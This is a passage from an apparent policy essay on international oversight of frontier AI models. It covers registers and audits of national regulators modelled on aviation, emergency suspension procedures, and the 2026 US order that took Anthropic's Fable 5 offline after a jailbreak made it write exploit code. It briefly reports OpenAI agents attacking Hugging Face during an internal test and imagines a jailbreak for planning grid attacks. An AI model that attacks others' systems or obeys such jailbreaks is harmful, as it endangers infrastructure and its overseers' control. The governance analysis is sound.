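All of them need some information from the list, but some of it would be dangerous to publish. McKernon and colleagues would let the public find out whether a model is registered but keep everything else confidential. Published test results could show attackers how to misuse a model, and the locations of data centres could help saboteurs. A secret government database is also a target. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records.

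An approved list would have to show hosts the conditions of approval as well as the model's name. The developer, version, authority, permitted uses, expiry date and status could be public. Hosts could also see the detailed safeguards and permitted sites, while test results stayed with regulators. A hash of the weights could be public too, since nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. Anyone who found an unaltered stolen copy could then recognise it, but the thief could also use the hash to prove to a buyer that the copy was genuine.

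### Three ways to keep an international list

Suppose Estmark's examiners tested Larkfield's safeguards only in English and missed that they fail in Portuguese. How far the mistake spreads depends on what the international body lists.

If the body approves each model itself, its own examiners may notice the failure. If they miss it, every member will allow the model, though correcting the list will fix the mistake everywhere. The World Health Organization (WHO) has done something similar for medicines since 2001. Its prequalification programme reviews manufacturers' evidence and inspects factories, and UN agencies use its list to decide what to buy. Each country's regulator still decides whether to allow a medicine, so a WHO mistake may not affect every country. Approving AI models this way would require international examiners to have the close access to laboratories that Trager and colleagues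 wanted to avoid.

A body that only compiled national approvals would list the model under Estmark's name, and Velden, which accepts Estmark's approvals, would let it in. If another country tested the model in Portuguese and refused it, the list would show the refusal beside the approval, giving Velden a reason to look again. Slow updates could also cause errors. If Estmark suspended the model on a Monday and the international list didn't change until Friday, hosts abroad could run it in good faith for four more days.

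If the body lists only the regulators whose approvals count, Larkfield won't appear on the international list. The mistake would be in Estmark's register, and every country that relied on Estmark would repeat it. A wrong decision by the body could do more damage, because if it listed an incompetent regulator that had approved forty models, all forty approvals would count abroad. WHO also keeps a list of regulators, and in October 2023 it named the first WHO-listed authorities, those of South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland. Each listing covers particular products and regulatory tasks. An AI body could likewise accept a regulator's judgement on cyberattacks but not on biological weapons.

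A list of regulators fits the IAIO best, because the IAIO would certify states without examining models. But a host checking one file would have to search several national registers. The body could solve this with a combined index that automatically copied entries and changes of status from the registers of approved regulators. Hosts would have one place to look, and each decision would still be listed under the regulator that made it. The index would also copy the Portuguese mistake, so the system would still depend on the body's ability to recognise competent regulators.

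## Can an international body audit national regulators?

Trager and colleagues modelled the IAIO partly on ICAO, the UN aviation agency, which has audited national regulators since 1999. According to ICAO, its audits had covered 187 of its 193 member states by January 2025, and those 187 oversee 99% of international air traffic.

### How ICAO scores a regulator

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* covers 2022 to 2024, when auditors worked from a standard list of 790 questions. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of safety oversight. Five of these concern what a state sets up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with enough money and staff, training for its inspectors, and technical guidance. The other three concern the authority's duties to license airlines and pilots, keep checking them afterwards, and make sure they fix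 safety problems.

The burden of proof is on the state. For an answer to count as satisfactory, ICAO requires evidence on every part of the question, and a state that can't supply it must draw up a plan to correct the problem. Auditors leave out questions that don't apply, such as those about aircraft design in a country that builds no aircraft. ICAO calls the resulting score "effective implementation":

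Score (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

The world average score was 68.67% at the end of 2024. Anyone can look up a state's scores in ICAO's online viewer, *Safety Audit Results*. Governments were warier of publicity at first. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that after the first round of audits, 75 states let ICAO publish a full summary report and another 87 agreed only to an executive summary.

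ICAO handles the most urgent cases separately from the score. It raises a "significant safety concern" when a state lets an airline or other licence holder keep operating below the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. All member states then receive the technical details, and each can decide what to do.

### Good laws, weak enforcement

States do better at writing rules than at enforcing them. These are ICAO's average scores for five of the eight elements:

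| Element | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Western and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Licensing | 69.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% | 48.5% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | 35.7% |

By this measure, countries in Western and Central Africa have better aviation laws than the world average, but they get little more than a third of the marks for resolving safety problems. Worldwide, scores for the five elements that a state sets up rose by an average of 9.6 points over the decade, while scores for the three that cover the authority's work in practice rose by 3.7. About 40% of states still have no working procedure for fining, restricting or suspending an airline that doesn't fix known faults in time.

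One reason is that a state can copy another country's regulations but has to find its own inspectors. ICAO reports that 45% of states don't ensure that their authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, partly because industry pays better. An AI regulator would find it even harder to recruit and keep staff if Thomas is right that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year.

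Audits can also encourage regulators to prepare for the audit instead of the job. In air navigation, ICAO found that authorities often write their inspectors' guidance to mirror the audit questions, so it doesn't make clear what inspectors should verify or how. Such an authority can truthfully tell auditors that its inspectors have guidance, even though the guidance is of little use to them.

A regulator's passing rating can also become out of date. Costa Rica held the top US rating for aviation oversight from 1996 until the FAA downgraded it after a reassessment in October 2018, according to Flight Safety Foundation. The lower rating can mean that an authority lacks trained staff or sound inspection procedures, so a country can lose its passing rating even if its laws stay the same. The FAA had the laws, staff and procedures that an auditor would look for, and it still certified the 737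 MAX.

### How a score of 80% can hide a fatal gap

Suppose Velden sets up its own AI regulator, and the IAIO audits it with 60 questions. Ten don't apply, because Velden has no large data centres. The regulator gives satisfactory answers to 40 of the other 50, so its score is 40 ÷ 50 = 80%, well above the average in aviation.

One of the ten questions Velden's regulator fails is whether it can revoke a licence. Parliament never gave it that power, so if a developer refuses to withdraw a dangerous model, the regulator can only write letters. It loses just two points for this, the same as for failing to keep its training records up to date.

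The formula adds up parts of oversight that depend on one another. To stop a dangerous model, a regulator has to notice the danger, decide to act, and have the power to act. If it succeeds at each of the first two steps 90% of the time but never at the third, its average score is 60%, but its chance of stopping the model is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0 = 0. Even a regulator that succeeded at each step 80% of the time would complete all three only about half the time (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51).

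An expert review for ICAO found that its average score was distorted too, because some audit questions had nothing to do with safety oversight. Following the experts' recommendations, ICAO added one score for the three practical elements alone and another for "priority" questions, which have the most effect on safety. These scores would help in Velden, but the priority score is still an average. If revocation were one of ten priority questions, and the regulator failed only that one, it would still score 90%.

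A significant safety concern would come too late, because ICAO's definition requires that somebody already be operating below the minimum requirements. The IAIO could not raise one until a licensed model became dangerous and Velden left it running. It would do better to list a few essential powers, including the powers to refuse, suspend and revoke licences, and withhold certification from any state whose regulator lacked one of them, whatever the state's score.

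### How a finding closes a market

Governments with large markets supply the penalty for poor oversight, and they don't simply copy ICAO's score.

The FAA makes its own assessment of each country whose airlines fly to the United States or share flight codes with American airlines. It uses ICAO's eight elements to assess the country's oversight, not individual airlines, according to FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. Countries that meet the standards get Category 1, and the rest get Category 2. Bahrain received its first Category 1 rating in November 2024, which allowed its airlines to serve the United States without limitation, according to FAA's *Bahrain Achieves its First Safety Assessment Rating* (2024). When Costa Rica dropped to Category 2, its airlines could keep their existing American routes but not start new ones.

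Under an FAA policy in the Federal Register (2022), the agency reviews its Category 1 countries at least once a year to choose which to reassess. Bad ICAO findings raise a country's risk, as do poor results when inspectors check its airlines' aircraft on the ground. Once the FAA notifies a country that it will be reassessed, it freezes its airlines' services to the United States at their current level and stops accepting the country's safety approvals under any mutual recognition agreement. The IAIO's members could copy this freeze. Estmark had a year to correct its regulator's faults before anyone penalised it, but under a rule like the FAA's, Velden would have stopped accepting new approvals from Estmark as soon as the problem came to light.

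The European Union publishes a list of banned airlines, which the European Commission decides with advice from an EU committee on air safety. In November 2026 the list had 154 airlines, 126 of them from 16 countries whose authorities the Commission considered inadequate, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026). When the Commission bans airlines because of an inadequate authority, the ban covers every airline that the authority certifies, whatever the airline's size or reputation.

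Estmark's developers would face the same collective punishment if Estmark lost its certification. But the Commission makes exceptions. It bans Angola's airlines as a group but lets in two of them, TAAG Angola Airlines and Heli Malongo. AI regulators could make a similar exception for a developer from an uncertified state if they were willing to examine its model themselves.

### Checks on laundered money and unsafe ships

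Trager and colleagues also drew on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. In FATF's mutual evaluations, experts from other countries grade a state's laws against those standards. They separately grade 11 outcomes that show whether the laws work, such as whether the authorities confiscate criminals' money. A country therefore can't make up for poor results with well-written laws. FATF publicly lists states with serious deficiencies, warning banks elsewhere to take more care with customers from there.

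Their third model, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), audits how well its members carry out its shipping conventions. As a second check, officials in other countries' ports can board a ship, compare its condition with its certificates and detain it if it is unsafe. These inspections can expose a government that certifies unsafe ships, even if its records are in order.

The equivalent for AI would be spot tests by countries that accept another country's approval. Velden could pick one of the models Estmark had approved, test its safeguards in Portuguese and send the result to the IAIO. One failure might be bad luck, but failures in three models out of four would suggest that Estmark's examiners were missing things. Velden would need only an ordinary customer's access, so Larkfield's secrets would be safe. These tests couldn't find dangers that appear only inside the laboratory.

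### Whether audits make regulators better

The FAA offers its own results as broad evidence that assessment works. Two-thirds of the authorities in its early assessments, published in 1994, had deficiencies. By 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1. However, the two figures cover different groups of countries. The FAA removes a country from its list after two years (formerly four) if none of the country's airlines serves the United States or shares codes with an American airline, and its aviation authority has little contact with the FAA. The later figure would therefore rise if a country failed, its airlines gave up on American routes and it dropped off the list.

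ICAO's average score for 159 states rose from 62.47% in 2014 to 68.67% in 2024. In repeat audits, the score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3, for a net gain of 4.9 points. ICAO takes this as a sign that its audits help, but 44% of the scores fell, and ICAO considers earlier results when it chooses whom to audit. If it tends to return to states that did unusually badly the first time, some of them would do better on the next visit even if the audit had no effect. Because scores change so much between visits, a difference of a few points between two countries means very little.

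Showing that audits prevent crashes is even harder. ICAO took the lowest rate of fatal accidents between 1975 and 1999 and applied it to the growing traffic of later years to project the number of accidents. Actual accidents fell below the projection after audits began. But aircraft technology also improved over the same period, as ICAO acknowledges, and there was no comparable group of countries without audits.

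The EU's airline bans have worked slowly or not at all. In June 2026, the Commission lifted a ban on Kyrgyzstan's airlines that began in 2006. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) credits two decades of progress in the country's oversight. Nepal's airlines have been banned since December 2013. Dagens PS's *Världens mest osäkra flygbolag* reports that two bills to split up Nepal's aviation authority are stuck in parliament, which endangers the government's aim of getting the ban lifted by January 2027.

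Dagens PS also counted at least 31 fatal accidents since 2016 among the airlines now on the list, with more than 400 deaths. Nepal had 15 of the accidents and 176 of the deaths, which shows that a European ban doesn't protect passengers on domestic flights there. The count isn't evidence that listed airlines are more dangerous than others, because it includes no accident rate per flight and many of the Nepalese crashes involved helicopters and small aircraft in the mountains. A better study would compare accident rates before and after a ban with rates in similar countries that the EU didn't ban.

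The list may also understate the Commission's influence. According to KT Press, the Commission says that countries under scrutiny often improve their oversight to avoid a ban. Countries that reform in time never appear on the list, so a study of listed countries alone would miss them.

On this evidence, audits are good at finding weak regulators, and the threat of losing a market gives governments a reason to respond. The evidence that audits alone improve enforcement is much weaker, and enforcement is what the IAIO would most need to improve.

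### An audit for AI regulators

An AI audit could take ICAO's questions as a starting point, but it should put more weight on what the regulator has done with real applications. It would have to cover at least these matters:

| Subject | What the auditors would do | What would fail the regulator outright |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Read the statute and ask staff to show how they would suspend a model that night | No power to refuse, suspend or revoke |
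| Staff | Compare the examiners' numbers and skills with their workload, and give them a test model | No examiner able to run the main tests |
| Independence | Trace the regulator's funding, its staff's links to developers, and who carried out each test | A developer can choose or remove its own examiner |
| Licence decisions | Reopen past decisions and have some tests repeated | A licence for a model that plainly failed the regulator's own criteria |
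| Incidents | Follow reports from the day they arrived to the day of the remedy | A known and serious danger left in place |
| Trade secrets | Check who could open developers' files and who did | Any outsider can copy model weights |

Reopening decisions would be the best way to tell a competent regulator from one that only keeps good records. Suppose Estmark licensed twelve models in a year and got three of them wrong. If the auditors reopened four decisions at random, they would miss all three mistakes about 25% of the time (9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10 × 6/9). If they reopened eight, the chance would fall to about 2%. But if there were only one bad decision, a sample of four would miss it two times out of three. With so few licences, the auditors should reopen every decision about a model with seriously dangerous abilities and a sample of the rest.

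The auditors could choose which tests to repeat and watch Estmark's staff run them, without handling the models themselves. This would go further than the visit in Larkfield's story, where the inspectors only read the file, but the weights would stay with Estmark and Larkfield.

The test model would check the examiners' skill more directly. The IAIO could take an open-weight model, train a flaw into it, such as safeguards that fail in one language, and ask each regulator to find it. Medical laboratories take similar tests with samples whose contents the organiser already knows. No developer's secrets would be at risk, and every regulator would face the same problem. But the regulators would know there was a flaw to find, so they might look harder than they usually do.

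A regulator's independence depends partly on who does the testing. ICAO expects states to supervise people who carry out safety work on an authority's behalf, and almost half of states don't do this effectively. Estmark's examiners had accepted several of Larkfield's own results without repeating them. An auditor should ask what share of the evidence behind each licence came from the developer, and how often the regulator had checked such evidence and found it wrong. If the regulator has never found any of it wrong, the developer may be unusually honest, or the regulator may not be checking properly.

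To examine how a regulator follows up incidents, auditors could start with a well-known one, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They would ask when the regulator found out, what it made the developer change, and whether it now tests other developers' models for the same behaviour. A separate body should investigate the most serious cases, because the regulator may have approved the model and may itself be at fault. States have been slow to arrange this in aviation. According to ICAO, only 44% have set up an independent authority to investigate accidents, and only 38% have a proper process for investigating serious incidents that could have ended in a crash.

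ICAO's audits of how states protect airports and aircraft from attack are a useful precedent for handling secrets. ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* explains that other member states see only two charts from such an audit, one on the state's oversight and one on its compliance with security standards. The IAIO could publish its marks for each subject and keep the evidence in Estmark. ICAO sends every member the full technical details of urgent safety findings, but the IAIO should share less. A notice that Estmark had failed to suspend a dangerous model would give Velden enough to act on without revealing how to get past the model's safeguards. However, Velden would have to trust the auditors' judgement without seeing the evidence.

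### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

An aviation authority usually oversees several airlines and many pilots, and can ground one airline while the others keep flying. But Estmark has only one frontier developer, Larkfield. Its regulator might depend on Larkfield for its fees, expertise and reason to exist, and every penalty would fall on a company the government regards as a national asset. Audit questions cannot remove that pressure, though having few developers makes it practical to examine every important decision.

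AI also changes much faster than aircraft. ICAO lists 36 audits for the three years to 2024, excluding narrower reviews and follow-up visits. At that rate, auditing all 193 members would take about 16 years. The FAA considers its own assessments unreliable after two years without regular contact, and even one year may be too long for AI. The IAIO could manage yearly visits because only a few states host frontier developers. It would not need an enormous staff, since ICAO has 114 auditors on its roster for the whole world.

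Keeping the questions up to date would be harder. ICAO published new questions on safety management at the end of 2024 and planned to use them from July 2025, but later postponed them to audits starting after 1 August 2026, some twenty months after publication. If a new generation of models arrived every four months, an AI audit on that timetable would be five generations behind. The IAIO could keep the questions about legal powers and independence fixed for years and let a technical committee replace the tests at short notice.

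The IAIO would also have few accidents to learn from. Aviation authorities know from decades of crashes which failures kill people, so ICAO can identify the audit questions that matter most. An AI auditor would have to guess which questions those are. If a state scored 90% and had no catastrophe for ten years, that could be because its regulator was excellent or because its developers were lucky.

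The most important difference is who would be audited. Of the 16 countries whose oversight the EU considers inadequate, twelve are in Africa, and most have more to lose from exclusion than Europe does. The IAIO's main subjects would be the United States and China. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, warn that the states leading in AI may be the most averse to global rules, and that a central body will probably have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Even ICAO has trouble getting access. States postponed ten of its planned activities between 2022 and 2024, a sharp increase, and it now has a procedure that can lead to a significant safety concern for a state that repeatedly puts off its auditors. ICAO also borrows experts from governments, including those of the United States and China, and an AI body that did the same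 would give one rival's experts access to the other's files.

Russia shows what a large state can do when others close their markets to it. After invading Ukraine, Russia kept more than 500 Western-built aircraft that its airlines had leased from abroad and re-registered them without valid airworthiness certificates. The EU has banned 22 Russian airlines as a result, according to Dagens PS, but they can still fly at home. Nearly a fifth of the fleet of Russia's eleven largest airlines is now grounded for lack of spare parts. A state that lost its AI certification could likewise keep running its models at home, and shortages would affect it more slowly, because trained models don't wear out and the chips that run them can last for years.

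## What suspending or revoking a licence can stop

A state that loses its certification can keep running its models at home, so regulators also need powers over individual models and developers. A regime like Estmark's could use four different acts, which no international agreement yet provides for. It might divide them like this:

| Act | Plausible grounds | Who decides | Notice | Appeal | What must stop |
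|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a model | A credible report that users can bypass its safeguards | The national regulator | None in an emergency, but written reasons within days | To a court that rules within days | Use of that model, for a fixed period |
| Revoking a model's approval | A serious danger that the developer can't fix, or falsified test results | The national regulator, after a full review | Several weeks, with the evidence | To a court, while the model stays suspended | Hosting, sale and use of that model, including by the developer's own staff |
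| Revoking a developer's licence | A hidden training run, or repeated breaches | The national regulator, with a court's consent | One or two months | To a higher court | New frontier training, and possibly all the developer's models |
| Withdrawing a state's certification | A regulator that can't or won't enforce the rules | The international body | Up to a year to correct the fault | To experts from uninvolved states | Other members' acceptance of the state's approvals, and their chip sales to it |

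A suspension can rest on weaker evidence than a revocation because it is short and reversible, but it still needs a fast appeal. If Ball is right that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months after release, an appeal won after six months would come too late for the developer to recover much of that cost.

Revoking a developer's licence could cause the most unintended harm. If a developer hid a training run, its older models might still be safe, and hospitals might depend on them. If losing the licence made the company collapse, nobody would be monitoring those models for misuse or guarding their weights. The regulator could avoid this by barring the developer from new training while a licensed caretaker ran the older models.

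### The order of 12 June 2026

The American government tried something close to a model suspension in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, or a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day.

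On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, one of them told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

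Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever located, according to a Bloomberg report based on a copy of his letter (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times). The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. American customers could legally have kept using Fable. But Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

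Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted to block Fable for Americans too. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) gives this some support, reporting an official's account that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release altogether.

Anthropic's technical staff met Department of Commerce officials on 15 June, but Herrera and Nolan understood that the talks had reached an impasse by the next day. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations, over 100 of them according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that officials had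 worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. Licensing authorities approve models in this way, although the administration had disclaimed compulsory licensing four weeks earlier.

### What is known about the reason

Anthropic's statements, the copies of the letter and Lutnick's post confirm what the order required and when it ended, but the reason for it is less certain. Reuters saw the letter, and its report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), describes Lutnick's concern that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Bloomberg read the same letter and found nothing in it to show why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports could be right, because Lutnick may have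 named a risk without giving evidence for it.

Anthropic confirms that Amazon found a bypass and that the order followed once the government learned of it. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said publicly that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly". A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the problem (*They screwed us*, 2026).

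Unnamed officials and other sources gave further explanations. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported concern about access to Mythos, but it was unclear which organisation had gained access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security. But another official told the Financial Times that a patch could end the dispute, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

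These explanations imply different ways to end the suspension. Anthropic could patch a jailbreak or vet its customers more strictly, but it couldn't repair the government's networks. A suspension order therefore needs to state what the developer must do to have the suspension lifted.

### Speed, fairness and customers abroad

The models were offline less than five hours after the letter arrived. Officials could act this quickly because the Department of Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, which, according to Lawfare, imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation a new rule normally needs. The government can evidently stop a hosted model within hours if the developer cooperates.

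The case for keeping the models off for 18 days is much weaker. The jailbreak got Fable to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all could produce the same demonstration. If so, attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company that had seen the Amazon report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line".

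Officials may not have known on 12 June how many of Mythos's hacking abilities the bypass had unlocked. If it had unlocked all of them, leaving Fable online over the weekend could have been reckless. That risk would justify a pause of a few days to find out. The eventual remedy was a new safety filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. The government could have required the filter and allowed other uses of Fable while Anthropic built it.

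The process was a bigger problem than the delay. Lutnick set no end date and gave Anthropic no specific evidence. Just Security noted that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required.

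The order's legality remains unsettled. Lawfare found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But Harvard Law Review observed that one of the rules Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, whereas his order covered every foreigner. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't control remote use, which is how customers use these models. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access. According to Rasser, the suit relied partly on the principle that Congress must clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. Legion dropped the case after the order was lifted (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*),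 so its challenge ended without a ruling.

Customers abroad had no part in the talks, and some waited longest to regain access. When Fable's return was announced, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos to its foreign partners. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect customers' nationality, according to Mondaq (2026). That could allow the next order to block only foreigners, which would be worse for them. Americans also lost access in June, and their complaints put pressure on the government to settle. That pressure would be weaker if Americans kept their access.

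### Private use and copied weights

Switching off a public service doesn't stop the developer from using the model internally. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign staff but not its American staff. A developer could keep using a suspended model to write code or help train its successor. Internal use can also affect other companies, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Estmark would have to order Larkfield to stop internal use too, then send inspectors to check access records and which weights are loaded on its machines.

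A small installation might still go undetected. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen of them could hold the model with 280 gigabytes to spare. Even MIRI's draft treaty would let a private owner keep sixteen H100s without monitoring.

A regulator can do even less about published weights. Once people have downloaded them, the developer has no link to the copies and can't switch them off. Anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send a 1,000-gigabyte file in a little over two hours. If 10,000 people downloaded Larkfield's weights and 99.9% obeyed an order to delete them, ten copies would remain, and the people holding them could make thousands more from each.

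Stolen weights are just as hard to recover. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model stayed in circulation.

Revoking approval for a published model can still limit its use. Cloud providers and model-sharing sites would have to remove it, and phone makers would have to stop building it into their products. Chip controls could limit the scale of any remaining use, because serving millions of customers or training a much stronger version takes far more than sixteen chips. But chip controls would do little to stop a gang that needed only one copy to attack a hospital.

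Courts could also make companies pay for harm they caused by supplying the model after its licence was revoked. They could hold the original developer liable for publishing the model carelessly, which might deter other developers from doing the same. Lawsuits would be less of a deterrent to criminals who stay anonymous.

A regulator should therefore require more evidence before allowing a developer to publish a model's weights than before allowing a hosted service. Estmark could require Larkfield to run a model on its own servers for six months before publishing the weights. If a serious flaw appeared in that time, the regulator could still suspend the model, which it could not do once the weights were public.

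### How the 737 MAX grounding spread

Aircraft are much easier to stop than AI models. When aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, airlines had 387 of the aircraft, each of which had a serial number and a known owner and needed a runway.

The authorities were still slow to act. After the first crash, in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, the FAA told airlines to give pilots new instructions while Boeing worked on the software. An internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying. A second crash followed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. A patch and monitoring, the mildest remedy on Rasser's list, can be the wrong choice if the regulator underestimates the danger.

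China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft the next day, when the FAA was still telling other authorities that it was airworthy. Many others followed on 12 March, but the United States waited until 13 March.

| Authority | Grounding | Permission to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | 2 December 2021 |
| Singapore | 12 March 2019 | 6 September 2021 |
| Australia | 12 March 2019 | 26 February 2021 |
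| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | 20 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

The other countries had relied on the FAA's original approval but kept the power to close their own airspace. Once a few of them used it, the rest had to explain why they still trusted the aircraft. Mutual recognition for AI models should likewise let each regulator block a model in its own country. Estmark would be reluctant to admit that it had approved a dangerous model, and Velden shouldn't have to wait for that admission before acting.

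A foreign regulator can also have a bad motive. China was developing a competitor to the 737 when it ordered the plane grounded, so a suspicious observer might have dismissed the order as protectionism, though the danger turned out to be real. Velden could likewise suspend Larkfield's model to help a local developer. Requiring Velden to publish its reasons and send the evidence to the international body would make this harder.

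When the FAA let the aircraft fly again, the other authorities made their own decisions. Europe required its own review, told pilots how to silence a false warning that had distracted the crews, and temporarily banned certain high-precision landings. Although the groundings had reached all the main markets within three days, China let the aircraft return more than a year after the United States did, and Chinese airlines waited until January 2023 to carry passengers on it again.

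### A procedure for the next emergency

Suppose a researcher contacts Estmark's regulator at 9 a.m. on a Monday with a method that makes Larkfield's model plan an attack on a power station's network. The regulator's duty staff try it that morning. They could judge the method by the four criteria Anthropic has proposed for jailbreaks: how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it. They would also try the request on weaker models.

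The method works, and the weaker models fail. By noon the regulator can issue an emergency suspension for up to 72 hours. It should use the narrowest order that will work. If Larkfield can reliably block all requests about industrial networks, the rest of the service can stay up. Otherwise the order should suspend the whole model. The order should identify the weights and safeguards it covers, apply to Larkfield's internal use, and state what Larkfield must fix. Rasser's 72-hour review would come before any restriction, giving an attacker time to do a lot of damage.

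The regulator notifies its foreign counterparts when it signs the order, and the international index marks the model as suspended. The notice describes the kind of danger but not the method. Hosts in Velden must stop too, but only for the same 72 hours, after which Velden's regulator decides for itself. If Velden had found the flaw first, it could have suspended the model at home and sent the same notice to Estmark.

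Hospitals and other critical users need a substitute as soon as a model is suspended. Estmark could keep a list of these users and require each to test an older approved model as a substitute twice a year. A hospital whose substitute failed might keep using the suspended model for 14 days, for named tasks and with a person checking every result. Foreign hospitals should get the same terms as domestic ones. Because every exemption keeps the model available to someone, the regulator should allow none if the weights may have been stolen or the model has started attacking other systems.

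By Thursday, the regulator must either lift the suspension or confirm the danger in writing, with an outside laboratory's agreement. If it confirmed the danger, it would have up to 30 days for a full review. Larkfield's cleared staff would see the evidence and could ask a judge to lift the order within five days. If the regulator missed the 30-day deadline, the order would lapse unless a judge granted a single 30-day extension. These limits would stop an understaffed regulator from leaving the model off indefinitely, but still give it a chance to keep a dangerous model off if the evidence was strong.

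If Larkfield produces a fix, the regulator and the outside laboratory test it against the original method and variations of that method. They also check how many harmless requests the new safeguards block. The model could return first to users whose identity Larkfield has checked, then to everyone a week later. Velden would get the test results at the same time and could add its own conditions, as Europe did with the 737 MAX.

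If Larkfield can't fix the flaw, the regulator revokes the approval and the index marks the model as revoked. Critical users lose their remaining exemptions on a published date, hosts delete their copies, and inspectors check that Larkfield has stopped using its own. The regulator keeps one copy under seal until Larkfield's right of appeal expires, in case a court wants further tests or Larkfield wins.

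## Would the states that host frontier developers join and comply?

An emergency procedure like this one works only if Estmark has already joined the regime and its government lets the regulator act. Without Estmark's cooperation, the regime can do little about Larkfield.

Joining would give Estmark's companies access to other members' markets and to advanced chips. It would also give Estmark some protection from careless developers abroad, because other members would have to restrain their developers too. But reviews would delay Larkfield's releases, and auditors might learn its secrets. Estmark's armed forces could also fall behind those of a rival that trained models without restrictions.

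Protection from accidents is a weak reason to join, because a state that stays out gets most of it anyway. Suppose ten states host frontier developers. Each state's compliance costs it 15 and cuts the world's expected losses from accidents by 50, a benefit the ten share equally. If all ten comply, each gains 50 and pays 15, for a net gain of 35. If one state stays out, it still gains 45 from the other nine and pays nothing. Every state has this same incentive to stay out, so the regime has to offer members something that outsiders can't get.

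### How large the coalition would have to be

The penalty usually proposed is loss of trade. Suppose Estmark's AI exports are worth 100 a year, complying still costs 15, and members refuse to buy from a state that breaks the rules. Exclusion then deters Estmark if the members buy more than 15% of its exports. If breaking the rules also brings a strategic gain worth 60, such as a lead in cyber weapons, the members must buy more than 75%. In general, exclusion deters a state when *sE* > *C* + *G*, where *E* is the value of its AI exports, *s* is the share the members buy, *C* is the cost of complying, and *G* is the strategic gain from breaking the rules.

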